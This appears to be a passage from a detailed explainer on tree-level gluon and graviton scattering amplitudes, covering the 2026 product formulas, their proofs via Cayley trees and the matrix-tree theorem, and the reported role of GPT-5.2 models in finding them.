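The authors tested the product formula against several properties that any gluon amplitude must have. One is U(1) decoupling, which holds because a particle without colour does not interact with gluons. It requires the amplitudes to add up to zero when one gluon is inserted at every position in a fixed ordering of the others. For the momenta in the example, A_1234 = 1, A_1342 = −1 and A_1423 = 0, which add up to zero. The formula also obeys the Kleiss–Kuijf relations, a larger family of equations between amplitudes with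 different orderings. It also obeys Weinberg's soft theorem, which requires that when the energy of gluon n goes to zero, the amplitude becomes ½(sg_{n−1,n} + sg_{n1}) times the amplitude without that gluon. The last factor of the product equals that prefactor, since [1,2⋯(n−1)] = [n1] by momentum conservation.

These tests would catch many wrong guesses, but the paper needs a proof to show that the formula follows from the Feynman rules.

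### The proof in three steps

Away from the aligned momenta, the current for a row of gluons is one over the product of the angle brackets between neighbours, like a Parke–Taylor denominator that does not close into a ring. When all the gluons in the row align, the master identity adds a delta-function remainder to the recursion. Its coefficient, for the row 2, …, n, is

V = ∏_{m=2}^{n−1} sg_{m,m+1} Θ(−[2⋯m, (m+1)⋯n] / [m,m+1]).

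A second quantity, V̄, is the same as V but with a plus sign instead of a minus sign inside Θ. Guevara and colleagues later named the graviton counterparts of V and V̄ the retarded and advanced vertices. Such remainders can occur in any stretch of neighbouring gluons, so the general amplitude is a sum over all the ways to divide the row into consecutive blocks. Each block of two or more gluons contributes a factor built from V's. The difference V − V̄, which comes from the two products of step functions in the master identity, then joins the blocks.

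The first step of the proof is to show that V is zero in R_1. For V to be nonzero, every cut of the row would have to satisfy a strange condition. If the gluons to the left of the cut have a higher average z̃ than those to the right, the gluon just left of the cut must have a lower z̃ than the one just right of it, and vice versa. This can't happen at every cut. Let z̄ be the average z̃ of the row, weighted by the positive ω's, and let S_m be the sum of ω_i(z̃_i − z̄) over the gluons up to m. Then

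Σ_m S_m(z̃_m − z̃_{m+1}) = Σ_i ω_i(z̃_i − z̄)².

The right-hand side is positive, so at least one term on the left-hand side is too. S_m has the same sign as the difference between the left and right averages, so the condition fails at that cut and the step function is zero. For the row 0, 1, 3, the two terms on the left-hand side are 4/3 and 10/3, and both cuts fail. The paper calls the vanishing of V a causality condition because it resembles an equation from time-ordered perturbation theory, an older way of organizing calculations by the order in which interactions happen.

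In the second step, the argument applies to every stretch of outgoing gluons, so every block of two or more contributes zero to the sum. Only the division into single gluons remains, and it gives −(V − V̄) = V̄.

The third step evaluates V̄. Momentum conservation turns [2⋯m, (m+1)⋯n] into [1,2⋯m], and each factor becomes a sign s multiplied by Θ(st), where s = sg_{m,m+1} and t = sg_{1,2⋯m}. That product is s when s = t and 0 otherwise, so it equals ½(s + t). Multiplying the factors gives the formula.

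*Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) independently recovers the gluon paper's examples in the light-cone gauge, another way of setting up the gluon field.

### Who did what

The problem came from the physicists. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Strominger, Skinner and Guevara already suspected the amplitudes were nonzero, and that Guevara had worked out a very complicated expression for them. The group could not simplify it. They tried ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, but Strominger recalled that "it just fumbled". In January 2026 he took the problem to OpenAI at the invitation of his former student Lupsasca.

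OpenAI gave this account in its February post. The human authors computed the cases up to six gluons by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro reduced their results to the short products that hold in R_1, noticed the pattern and conjectured the formula for all n. An internal version of GPT-5.2, running in software that organized its work, then spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The authors checked the formula by hand against the Berends–Giele recursion and the properties described above. According to the Harvard Gazette, breaking down the solution, checking it and writing the paper took a week.

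Accounts differ on who found the half-collinear regime. Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, based on an interview with Lupsasca, credits the model. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) credits the physicists and traces the idea to earlier papers by Witten and others. Latent Space probably means the region R_1, since it describes the limiting case as one particle decaying into n − 1 others. Simplifying the formulas there may well have been the model's idea, but OpenAI's post does not settle this.

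It is also unclear how independently the internal model worked. Anthropic wrote that the model derived the formula independently, whereas Latent Space reports that the team started a fresh session and gave it the context of what they had learned. *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026), a post on the amplitudes physicist's blog 4gravitons, points out that OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the outputs for the gluon work, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the models had. Latent Space adds that the proof used a technique unknown to the authors, which fits 4gravitons' observation that none of them is known for regularly using time-ordered perturbation theory. The missing record leaves the credit uncertain, but readers can still check the result because the paper contains the proof.

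The gluon paper stated that its construction "generalizes directly from gluon to graviton amplitudes". OpenAI said in a post on 13 February that this extension had been done with GPT-5.2's help. The graviton proof follows the same three steps, but gravitons carry no colour and have no ordering. Any graviton can join any other, so the sum over consecutive blocks becomes a sum over all possible groupings, and the row of neighbours becomes a sum over trees.

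## How is the graviton amplitude computed for any number of particles?

The graviton calculation follows the gluon one closely. GPT-5.2 Pro did much of the derivation, using the gluon paper as a template. Guevara and colleagues compress several steps, which appear in more detail in the chat transcript OpenAI (2026) released with the paper.

### The unordered recursion

Gravitons 1 to n − 1 have positive helicity and graviton n has negative helicity. For a set S of positive-helicity gravitons, let F_S be the off-shell current and P_S the total momentum. As with gluons, [A,B] means the bracket of the summed λ̃ of group A with the summed λ̃ of group B. The current of a single graviton is 1, and larger currents follow from

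F_S = 1/(P_S² + iε) × Σ [A,B]² F_A F_B.

The sum includes every way to split S into two nonempty groups, A and B, counting each split once. In the gluon recursion, A and B had to be neighbouring stretches of a row, and the bracket was not squared.

This recursion uses only vertices that join three lines, although Einstein's theory has vertices that join any number. Miller explains that three-line vertices are enough because, in a suitable gauge, tree diagrams with a single negative-helicity graviton contain only one kind of vertex, which joins two positive-helicity lines to a negative-helicity one. This vertex on its own defines self-dual gravity, a simplified theory whose classical solutions contain waves of only one helicity.

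For two gravitons, the recursion gives F_12 = [12]²/(⟨12⟩[12]) = [12]/⟨12⟩. For three, there are three possible last mergers. The momenta of the gluon example will do again, with gluons 2, 3 and 4 renamed gravitons 1, 2 and 3, and the incoming gluon renamed graviton 4:

λ̃_1 = (1, 0), λ̃_2 = (1, 1), λ̃_3 = (1, 3), λ̃_4 = (−3, −4).

The brackets are [12] = −1, [13] = −3, [23] = −2, [14] = 4, [24] = 1 and [34] = −5. As long as graviton 4 is off shell, the other three can have any values of z. With z = 2, 1 and 0, the angle brackets are ⟨12⟩ = 1, ⟨13⟩ = 2 and ⟨23⟩ = 1, and P² = −1 − 6 − 2 = −9. The three mergers then contribute

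[12,3]² F_12/P² = 25 × (−1)/(−9) = 25/9,
[13,2]² F_13/P² = 1 × (−3/2)/(−9) = 1/6,
[23,1]² F_23/P² = 16 × (−2)/(−9) = 32/9,

which add up to 13/2.

### Trees in place of chains

There is a way to get 13/2 without the recursion. Draw a point for each graviton and connect the points with lines, called edges, so that every point can be reached from every other and no loop forms. Such a graph is a Cayley tree. Give the edge between i and j the factor [ij]/⟨ij⟩, multiply the factors of all the edges in a tree, and add up the results for all possible trees:

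F_S = Σ_trees ∏_edges [ij]/⟨ij⟩.

In the example, the edge factors are −1 for 1–2, −3/2 for 1–3 and −2 for 2–3. There are three trees on three points, one for each choice of the middle point. Multiplying the edge factors in each tree gives 3/2, 2 and 3, which again sum to 13/2.

Cayley trees differ from Feynman diagrams in that they represent particles as points, each with any number of edges, rather than as the ends of lines. The individual contributions don't match either, as the two sets of three numbers show. For four positive-helicity gravitons, the counts also differ, with 15 diagrams and 16 trees. Miller suggests thinking of the trees as gravity's counterpart of colour orderings. The sum over trees plays the role that the single Parke–Taylor chain plays in the gluon current.

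The tree formula predates the 2026 papers. Miller traces its ingredients to Zvi Bern, Lance Dixon and two co-authors, who called the trees "elk diagrams" and knew that their current was essentially an MHV graviton amplitude. Nguyen, Spradlin, Volovich and Wen later found the trees independently while studying MHV amplitudes.

To prove the formula, one needs an identity for P². Removing an edge between u and v breaks a tree into two parts. Call the part containing u A and the part containing v B. Then for every tree on S,

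P_S² = Σ_edges ⟨uv⟩[A,B].

The bracket [A,B] is the sum of all [ij] with i in A and j in B, so each [ij] appears once for every edge on the path from i to j, multiplied by that edge's ⟨uv⟩ = z_u − z_v. The intermediate z's cancel along the path, leaving z_i − z_j = ⟨ij⟩. The right-hand side is therefore the sum of ⟨ij⟩[ij] over all pairs, which is P_S². In the example, the tree 1–2–3 gives ⟨12⟩[1,23] + ⟨23⟩[12,3] = −4 − 5 = −9, and the tree 2–1–3 gives ⟨12⟩[13,2] + ⟨13⟩[12,3] = 1 − 10 = −9.

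GPT-5.2 Pro used this identity in the transcript to show that the trees satisfy the recursion. Multiplying a tree's product by P_S² gives one term for each edge. In the term for the edge u–v, the factor ⟨uv⟩ cancels that edge's denominator, leaving [A,B][uv] times the products for a tree on A and a tree on B. Trees on S that break into the same two smaller trees differ only in which point of A connects to which point of B, and summing [uv] over these connections gives a second factor of [A,B]. The total is [A,B]² F_A F_B summed over all splits, as the recursion requires. Miller instead proves the result by adding an edge to each tree to form a loop.

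### The contact term

The proof ignores ε, so it holds only while the momenta are not aligned. With ε restored, the factor for an edge becomes

[uv]²/((p_u + p_v)² + iε) = |[uv]|/(b + iε),

where b is ⟨uv⟩ times the sign of [uv]. The gluon factor has [uv] in place of its square, which leaves the sign of [uv] where gravity has |[uv]|.

Let T_S be the sum over trees with these new factors. It satisfies the recursion only up to a remainder:

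T_S − δ_S V_S = 1/(P_S² + iε) × Σ [A,B]² T_A T_B.

Here δ_S is a power of i times a product of delta functions that set all the z's in S equal. The remainder, δ_S V_S, is called the contact term.

The coefficient V_S comes from the master identity of the gluon paper, applied to one tree at a time. The formula for P_S² is a linear relation between P_S² and the b's of the tree's edges,

P_S² + Σ_edges a b = 0,

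where a is −[A,B] times the sign of [uv]. As before, a remainder survives only if all the coefficients have the same sign. Since P_S² has the coefficient 1, every a must be positive, which means that [A,B] and [uv] have opposite signs at every edge. Adding up the trees gives

V_S = Σ_trees ∏_edges |[uv]| Θ(−[A,B]/[uv]).

This is the retarded vertex, which is defined as 1 for a single graviton. For two gravitons, the only edge has [A,B] = [12], so the ratio is 1, the step function is zero, and V_12 = 0. A contact term can therefore appear only with three or more gravitons.

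### Putting the last graviton on shell

The amplitude is the limit of P² times the current as P² goes to zero. In the transcript, GPT-5.2 Pro took this limit explicitly, again one tree at a time. The formula for P² turns the product P²T into a sum of terms, each with one denominator missing, which is the form to which the master identity applies. Since P² is now zero, the linear relation contains only the b's of the edges. No coefficient is fixed at 1 any more, and a tree can contribute if its a's are all positive or all negative.

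The trees with all a's positive give V again. Those with all a's negative give the advanced vertex V̄, which has the same formula as V but without the minus sign inside Θ. The master identity subtracts V̄ from V, so the limit of P²T is (V − V̄) times delta functions. With the remaining signs included, the contribution to the stripped amplitude is V̄ − V.

For three gravitons V_12 = 0 and V̄_12 = |[12]|, so M_123 = |[12]|, in agreement with the value found earlier by changing variables. With four gravitons V̄ − V is still the whole answer, but there are now three trees:

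| Tree | Ratios [A,B]/[uv] | Product of the sizes of [uv] | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2–3 | 4 and 5/2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 to V̄ |
| 1–3–2 | 4/3 and 1/2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 to V̄ |
| 2–1–3 | −1 and 5/3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | none |

The tree 2–1–3 contributes nothing because its ratios have opposite signs, so one of its step functions is zero in V and the other is zero in V̄. No tree has two negative ratios, so V_123 = 0 and M_1234 = 2 + 6 = 8.

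### A formula for four gravitons

The step functions can be eliminated. For a tree with two edges and ratios r and s,

Θ(r)Θ(s) − Θ(−r)Θ(−s) = ½[sg(r) + sg(s)],

and momentum conservation replaces each [A,B] with a bracket that contains graviton 4, such as [12,3] = [34]. One then collects the terms that contain |[12]|. They come from the trees 1–2–3 and 2–1–3 and add up to

½|[12]| sg_34 ([23] + [13]) = ½|[12]| |[34]|,

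since [13] + [23] is [12,3], or [34]. The terms with |[13]| and |[23]| combine in the same way, and the result is

M_1234 = ½(|[12]||[34]| + |[13]||[24]| + |[14]||[23]|).

For the example, the formula gives ½(5 + 3 + 8) = 8, which matches the result from the trees. The formula treats all four gravitons alike, even though the trees connected only gravitons 1, 2 and 3.

An even shorter form follows from the standard identity

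[12][34] − [13][24] + [14][23] = 0,

which holds for any four λ̃. It implies that the largest of the three absolute values equals the sum of the other two, here 8 = 5 + 3. Half their total is therefore just the largest one, and

M_1234 = max(|[12][34]|, |[13][24]|, |[14][23]|).

For the four gravitons in the first table of the introduction, the three products are 9, 15 and 24, so M_1234 = 24.

V can be nonzero. With λ̃ = (1, 0), (−1, 1), (1, −3) and (−1, 2), the ω's of gravitons 2 and 4 are negative. The tree 1–2–3 now has two negative ratios and contributes 2 to V. The tree 1–3–2 contributes 6 to V̄, and the remaining tree contributes nothing. The amplitude is therefore 6 − 2 = 4. The formula gives the same value, since the three products are 1, 3 and 4.

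### How gravitons differ from gluons

Like the gluon amplitude, the graviton amplitude has chambers. The earlier table of gluon chambers varied the z̃ of one outgoing gluon, which is now graviton 2. Writing y for this z̃, the two stripped amplitudes for the same momenta are:

| y | Gluons, A_1234 | Gravitons, M_1234 |
|---|---|---|
| below −3 | −1 | y² − 6y |
| −3 to 0 | 0 | 9 − 6y |
| 0 to 3/2 | 1 | 9 − y² |
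| 3/2 to 3 | 1 | 6y − y² |
| 3 to 6 | 0 | 6y − 9 |
| above 6 | −1 | y² − 9 |

The gluon amplitude jumps at each of its walls, whereas the graviton amplitude is continuous and only its slope jumps. At the y = 6 wall, for example, the graviton expressions for the two sides both equal 27. The graviton amplitude also has an extra wall at y = 3/2, where [24] changes sign. Gravitons 2 and 4 correspond to gluons 3 and 1, which are not neighbours in the colour ordering, so the gluon formula does not contain their bracket.

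The main differences, for any number of particles, are:

| | Gluons | Gravitons |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed groupings | consecutive blocks of an ordered row | any partition of the set |
| Current for unaligned momenta | one chain of neighbours | sum over Cayley trees |
| Factor for each link in V and V̄ | sign of [uv] | absolute value of [uv] |
| Stripped amplitude inside a chamber | an integer | a polynomial of degree n − 2 in the square brackets |
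| Effect of relabelling | cyclic and reflection symmetry, U(1) decoupling and Kleiss–Kuijf relations | no change under any permutation |

The gluon vertex is the graviton vertex restricted to one tree, the chain that connects each gluon to the next, with signs in place of absolute values. The degree is n − 2 because a tree on n − 1 points has n − 2 edges, and each edge contributes one square bracket.

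### Preamplitudes and the full recursion

With five or more gravitons, the calculation needs more than V̄ − V for the whole set, because the off-shell current also contains terms in which only some of the gravitons have aligned. For example, gravitons 1, 2 and 3 can leave a contact term that sets their z's equal, while graviton 4 has a different z. An aligned block behaves as one massless graviton whose λ̃ is the sum of its members' λ̃'s, and it can connect to other blocks through the edges of a tree.

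The full current is therefore a sum over all ways to partition S into blocks S_1, …, S_A:

F_S = Σ_partitions T_{S_1⋯S_A} × M̄_{S_1}δ_{S_1} ⋯ M̄_{S_A}δ_{S_A}.

T_{S_1⋯S_A} is the tree sum with one point for each block, and the coefficient M̄ is what Guevara and colleagues call a preamplitude. It is 1 for a single graviton and 0 for two. For three or more,

M̄_S = −Σ V_{S_1⋯S_A} M̄_{S_1} ⋯ M̄_{S_A},

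where the sum includes the partitions into at least three blocks. Partitions into two blocks would add nothing, since V with two entries is zero.

Guevara and colleagues showed in detail for gluons why this solves the recursion, and the graviton argument is the same. Inserting the formula for the current into the right-hand side of the recursion gives terms that each contain a partition of A and a partition of B, which together make a partition of S. For each combined partition, the identity with the contact term turns the sum over all ways to distribute its blocks between A and B into T minus δV for those blocks. The T's reproduce every term of F_S that has two or more blocks. The contact terms align all of S, so together they must equal the one remaining term, in which S is a single block. This condition defines M̄_S.

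It remains to put graviton n on shell, which replaces each T with V̄ − V, up to signs and delta functions. The single-block term has no denominator to cancel P², so it vanishes. The result is

M_{1⋯n} = Σ (V̄_{S_1⋯S_A} − V_{S_1⋯S_A}) M̄_{S_1} ⋯ M̄_{S_A},

summed over all partitions of gravitons 1 to n − 1 into two or more blocks. This is the general recursion of the graviton paper. It holds for any aligned momenta and is equivalent to summing the tree-level Feynman diagrams.

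### Five gravitons

For five gravitons the recursion partitions the set {1, 2, 3, 4}. Any partition with a block of two contributes nothing, because that block's preamplitude is zero. What remains is the partition into four single gravitons, together with the four partitions that separate one graviton from the other three:

M_12345 = V̄_1234 − V_1234 − |[15]|V_234 − |[25]|V_134 − |[35]|V_124 − |[45]|V_123.

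The factor |[15]| is V̄ for two blocks, one containing graviton 1 and the other containing gravitons 2, 3 and 4. By momentum conservation, the second block's λ̃ is −λ̃_1 − λ̃_5, so its bracket with λ̃_1 has the same absolute value as [15].

There are 16 trees on four points and 3 on three points, so the formula written out has 2 × 16 + 4 × 3 = 44 terms, each a product of three brackets and their step functions. For particular momenta, most of these terms are zero.

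Swapping any two gravitons should leave M_12345 unchanged, but the formula singles out graviton 5. An example with

λ̃_1 = (1, 0), λ̃_2 = (1, 1), λ̃_3 = (1, 3), λ̃_4 = (1, 9), λ̃_5 = (−4, −13)

shows how the terms conspire to keep the symmetry. If the incoming graviton 5 has negative helicity, every V in the formula is zero, and six of the sixteen trees contribute to V̄_1234, for a total of 780.

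Now let graviton 2 be the one with negative helicity. The trees must then connect gravitons 1, 3, 4 and 5. Only one tree contributes to V̄, with a value of 1,794, and five contribute to V, with a total of 774. Two of the preamplitude terms are also nonzero. One is |[23]|V_145 = 2 × 117 = 234 and the other is |[12]|V_345 = 1 × 6 = 6. The amplitude is

1,794 − 774 − 234 − 6 = 780,

the same as before. Without the preamplitudes it would have come out as 1,020.

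### The explicit solution

M̄ is defined in terms of smaller M̄'s, so applying the definition repeatedly leaves only V's and V̄'s. Guevara and colleagues write the result as a sum over diagrams that look like ordinary Feynman trees. The lines start at gravitons 1 to n − 1 and merge at vertices, the last of which is the root. Every vertex except the root merges at least three lines and contributes −V for the λ̃'s arriving there. The root merges at least two and contributes V̄ − V.

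The five-graviton amplitude has five such diagrams. In one, all four lines meet at the root. In each of the other four, three lines merge first and the fourth joins them at the root. The six-graviton amplitude has 16 diagrams. Each V or V̄ in a diagram is itself a sum over Cayley trees.

The number of terms grows from 6 for four gravitons to 44 for five, 510 for six and 7,332 for seven. This growth is faster than exponential, although Guevara and colleagues describe it as exponential. There are (n − 1)^(n−3) Cayley trees that connect all n − 1 positive-helicity gravitons, which for ten gravitons is 9⁷, or 4,782,969.

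For unaligned momenta, the factor of an edge depends only on its two ends, so the matrix-tree theorem gives the sum over all trees as a single determinant. In the three-graviton example that gave 13/2, this is the determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows (−5/2, 1) and (1, −3). The theorem doesn't apply to V and V̄ in general, because the step function for an edge depends on how removing that edge divides the rest of the tree. Guevara and colleagues left open whether the general solution can be simplified.

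## What simple formula holds when one graviton decays into the others?

The general solution has 44 terms for five gravitons and 7,332 for seven. For one kind of decay they combine into a product of n − 2 factors, each a sum of square brackets. With four gravitons the product is

M_1234 = ([21] + [31]) × [32],

and the momenta of the previous section's four-graviton example make it (1 + 3) × 2 = 8, the value that the sum over trees gave.

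### The decay region

The first condition, which Guevara and colleagues had used for gluons, is that in some frame of reference ω_n is negative and every other ω is positive. As before, z̃_n is then the average of the outgoing z̃'s, weighted by their ω's.

For gravity, Guevara and colleagues add a second condition, that exactly one outgoing graviton has a z̃ above z̃_n. They call this graviton the outlier and label it n − 1. In the four-graviton example, the outgoing z̃'s are 0, 1 and 3 and their average, z̃_n, is 4/3, so the outlier is graviton 3, with z̃ = 3. In the five-graviton example, they are 0, 1, 3 and 9 and their average is 13/4, so the outlier is graviton 4, with z̃ = 9.

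It is convenient to number the remaining gravitons in order of z̃:

z̃_1 < z̃_2 < ⋯ < z̃_{n−2} < z̃_n < z̃_{n−1}.

The stripped amplitude is the same under every permutation, so relabelling gives any other order. With this numbering, [uv] is negative whenever u and v are outgoing and u < v.

The outlier condition hardly restricts the four-graviton case, because three outgoing z̃'s must have either one above the average and two below, or the reverse. The reverse case has a mirror-image formula, which appears in the chat transcript that OpenAI (2026) released. The switch between the two cases explains the extra wall at y = 3/2 in the earlier table of graviton chambers. Just below the wall, graviton 3 alone is above the average and the amplitude is 9 − y² = (3 + y)(3 − y). Just above it, graviton 1 alone is below the average and the amplitude is 6y − y² = y(6 − y). With five or more gravitons,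 the condition excludes some cases, since at least two z̃'s can lie on each side of the average.

### Every retarded vertex vanishes

The first step needs only the signs of the ω's. A tree contributes to the retarded vertex V only if [A,B]/[uv] is negative at every edge u–v, where A is the group on u's side of the cut and B the group on v's side. For outgoing gravitons this never happens, because every tree obeys

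Σ_edges [A,B](z̃_u − z̃_v) = Σ_{i<j} ω_iω_j(z̃_i − z̃_j)².

This is the earlier formula for P_S² with each z_i replaced by z̃_i, and the same cancellation along paths proves it. The right-hand side is the weighted variance of the z̃'s times the square of the total ω, which is why it is called the weighted-variance identity. The graviton paper mentions the identity without writing it out, but OpenAI's transcript contains a full statement and proof.

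The tree 2–1–3 in the four-graviton example shows how it works. The edge between 1 and 2 gives [13,2] × (0 − 1) = −1, and the edge between 1 and 3 gives [12,3] × (0 − 3) = 15. They add up to 14, which is also the sum of the squared differences, 1 + 9 + 4.

The gluon proof used the special case in which the tree is a chain. Here too, the right-hand side is positive, so at least one edge must give a positive term. Since [uv] has the same sign as z̃_u − z̃_v, the ratio [A,B]/[uv] is positive at that edge, and the tree contributes nothing to V. V is therefore zero for any set of two or more outgoing gravitons.

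The recursion then collapses as it did for gluons, because every preamplitude for two or more gravitons is zero. Only the partition into single gravitons remains:

M_{1⋯n} = V̄_{1⋯n−1}.

For five gravitons this step cuts the 44 terms to 16, one for each tree on four points.

It also removes walls that the general recursion seems to have. The five-graviton recursion contains V_123, and one of the step functions in V_123 switches when z̃_2 passes the weighted average of z̃_1 and z̃_3. But V_123 is zero on both sides of that wall, so the amplitude keeps the same form.

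### What the outlier condition adds

A tree contributes to V̄ if all its ratios [A,B]/[uv] are positive. By momentum conservation,

[A,B] = [n,A] = ω_nω_A(z̃_n − z̃_A),

where ω_A is the total ω of group A and z̃_A its weighted average. Since ω_n is negative, this bracket is positive if the group's average lies above z̃_n and negative if it lies below. In general, one has to know every graviton in group A to find its sign.

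In the decay region, whether a group's average is above or below z̃_n depends only on whether the group contains the outlier. A group without the outlier contains only gravitons below z̃_n, so its average is also below z̃_n. If a group contains the outlier, the gravitons outside it are all below z̃_n, so the group's average must be above z̃_n to balance them.

Since [uv] is negative for an edge u–v with u < v, [n,A] must be negative too, so the outlier must be on v's side of the cut. This has to hold at every edge, so a tree survives exactly when each step towards the outlier leads to a higher label. Guevara and colleagues call these increasing trees, with the outlier as the root. In the four-graviton example, the increasing trees are 1–2–3 and 1–3–2, the same two that contributed 2 and 6 before. The tree 2–1–3 is not increasing, because the path from graviton 2 to the outlier starts by going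 down to 1.

In an increasing tree, every graviton except the root has one neighbour closer to the root, which can be any graviton with a higher label. There are n − 2 choices for graviton 1, n − 3 for graviton 2, and so on down to one for graviton n − 2. This gives (n − 2)! increasing trees, compared with (n − 1)^(n−3) Cayley trees.

| Gravitons | Cayley trees | Increasing trees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
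| 5 | 16 | 6 |
| 6 | 125 | 24 |
| 10 | 4,782,969 | 40,320 |

Even 40,320 terms would be a long formula, but the sum of these trees factorizes.

### The matrix-tree theorem

The matrix-tree theorem turns a sum over trees into a determinant. In its simplest form, it counts trees. For three points, each connected to the other two, the Laplacian matrix has the number of connections at each point on the diagonal and −1 for each connection elsewhere. Its rows are (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Deleting the last row and column leaves a matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Its determinant is 4 − 1 = 3, the number of trees on three points.

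To see why, let point 3 be the root and pick one connection leading out of each of points 1 and 2. There are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to do this, which is the product of the diagonal entries. In three of them, both points lead to the root, forming a tree. In the fourth, points 1 and 2 lead to each other, forming a loop. Subtracting the product of the off-diagonal entries removes this loop from the count. The same cancellation of loops works for any number of points. *Gravity Amplitudes from n-Space* (2012) has an equivalent version, in which the number of trees is the product of the Laplacian's nonzero eigenvalues divided by the number of points. The eigenvalues here are 0, 3 and 3, so the count is again 9/3 = 3.

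If the connections have weights, the weights replace the 1s. The determinant is then the sum, over all trees, of the product of each tree's weights. The determinant for unaligned momenta that gave 13/2 is an example.

The directed version of the theorem allows one-way connections. Row i then lists only the arrows leaving point i, and the determinant adds up the trees in which every arrow leads towards the root, whose row and column have been deleted. For increasing trees the arrows run from lower labels to higher ones, and the arrow from i to j has weight |[ij]| = [ji]. With five gravitons, deleting the row and column of the outlier leaves this matrix:

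| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [21] + [31] + [41] | −[21] | −[31] |
| 2 | 0 | [32] + [42] | −[32] |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | [43] |

No arrow leads to a lower label, so all the entries below the diagonal are zero and the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. In terms of choices, a loop would need an arrow to a lower label, so there are no loops to subtract. In the four-graviton example, the matrix has rows (4, −1) and (0, 2), so its determinant is 4 × 2 = 8.

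### The product formula

For n gravitons the result is

M_{1⋯n} = ∏_{i=1}^{n−2} ([i+1,i] + [i+2,i] + ⋯ + [n−1,i]),

where [i+1,i] means the bracket of the single gravitons i + 1 and i, and similarly for the others. With five gravitons,

M_12345 = ([21] + [31] + [41]) × ([32] + [42]) × [43].

For the five-graviton example, the formula gives (1 + 3 + 9) × (2 + 8) × 6 = 780, which matches the result of the full recursion. Multiplying out the parentheses gives 12 + 48 + 36 + 144 + 108 + 432, with one term for each of the six increasing trees. This expansion also proves the formula without the matrix-tree theorem, since choosing one bracket from each factor is the same as choosing a higher-labelled neighbour for each graviton.

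The formula depends on the order of the z̃'s, but another version does not. Because the λ̃'s add up to zero, so do the brackets [aj] of a fixed graviton a with all the others. The positive ones therefore have the same total as the negative ones, apart from the sign, and either total is half the sum of the absolute values:

S_a = ½ Σ_j |[aj]|.

In the decay region this equals the ath factor of the product. For graviton 1 of the four-graviton example the brackets are −1, −3 and 4, so S_1 = 4. For graviton 2 they are 1, −2 and 1, so S_2 = 2. The stripped amplitude is then

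M_{1⋯n} = S_1S_2 ⋯ S_{n−2}

for any ordering of the gravitons below z̃_n. Restoring the delta functions gives the paper's headline formula:

ℳ_n = i^(2−n) ∏_{a=1}^{n−2} (Σ_{[aj]>0} [aj]) × δ(⟨1n⟩) ⋯ δ(⟨n−1,n⟩) × δ²(λ̃_1 + ⋯ + λ̃_n).

Each S_a is a soft factor. As the energy of graviton a goes to zero, the amplitude approaches S_a times the amplitude without that graviton. Guevara and colleagues also derive the product from a symmetry of gravity, by adding one graviton at a time.

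The incoming graviton and the outlier have no factors of their own, and swapping their labels leaves the formula unchanged. This fits the lack of an absolute difference between incoming and outgoing particles in Klein space. In the four-graviton example, one line through the origin separates λ̃_4 from the other three λ̃'s, and another separates λ̃_3 from the rest. In a frame that matches the second line, graviton 3 decays and graviton 4 is the outlier.

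When two of the gravitons below z̃_n trade places, the bracket between them passes through zero. The first derivative of the amplitude jumps there, like that of |x| at x = 0, and the second derivative contains a delta function. Guevara and colleagues instead write that the first derivative contains the delta function.

### Where the formula stops

The simplest decay outside the region has five gravitons, with two outgoing z̃'s on each side of the average. For example, if all four outgoing ω's are 1 and the outgoing z̃'s are 0, 1, 3 and 5, then z̃_5 = 9/4. V is still zero and the amplitude is still V̄, but the step functions no longer reduce to a rule about labels.

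The edge between gravitons 2 and 3 shows the difficulty. Cutting it in the tree 1–2–3–4 leaves graviton 2 in a group with graviton 1. Their average is ½, which is below 9/4, so the step function is 1. Cutting it in the tree 1–3–2–4 leaves graviton 2 with graviton 4. Their average is 3, which is above 9/4, so the step function is 0. The matrix-tree theorem requires each edge to have the same weight in every tree, but the weight of this edge depends on the tree.

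Eight of the 16 trees contribute, for a total of 180. Treating graviton 4 as the outlier and using the ordered product would give 9 × 6 × 2 = 108.

Gluons avoid the problem because an ordered row has only one tree, the chain of neighbours. Cutting the chain after gluon m always leaves gluons 2 to m on one side, so each factor is known in advance. The gluon product therefore holds wherever one gluon decays into the rest. Guevara and colleagues say they introduced the outlier condition for gravitons because of the dependence on the whole tree. They offer no compact formula outside the decay region. In OpenAI's transcript, GPT-5.2 Pro suggested that regions with two outliers might lead to a sum over forests, which are sets of separate trees, but the paper does not pursue the idea. The failure of the matrix-tree theorem rules out one route to a short formula, though others may exist.

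### Hodges' determinant

For MHV gravitons, a determinant works without any such restriction. Andrew Hodges discovered it in 2012, according to *Towards the Gravituhedron* (2020), which describes it as a direct analogue of the Parke–Taylor formula. Hodges' matrix has one row and one column for each of the n gravitons, with entries

Φ_ij = [ij]/⟨ij⟩ for i ≠ j,
Φ_ii = −Σ_{j≠i} [ij]⟨jx⟩⟨jy⟩ / (⟨ij⟩⟨ix⟩⟨iy⟩).

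The choice of reference spinors x and y does not affect the result. To find the amplitude, one deletes any three rows and any three columns and takes the determinant of what remains. If the deleted rows are a, b and c, one divides by ⟨ab⟩⟨bc⟩⟨ca⟩, and then by the same expression for the deleted columns. Finally, one multiplies by ⟨rs⟩⁸, where r and s are the two negative-helicity gravitons.

With four gravitons only one entry remains. Take the momenta of the first table in the introduction, with z = 4, −5, 1 and 0, and let gravitons 3 and 4 have negative helicity, so that ⟨34⟩⁸ = 1. Deleting rows 1, 2 and 3 and columns 2, 3 and 4 leaves [41]/⟨41⟩ = 3/2. The two divisors are 162 and −30, so the result is −1/3240. Deleting columns 1, 2 and 4 instead leaves −9, with divisors 162 and 180, and the result is −1/3240 again. (Some other deletions reverse the sign, which depends on convention.)

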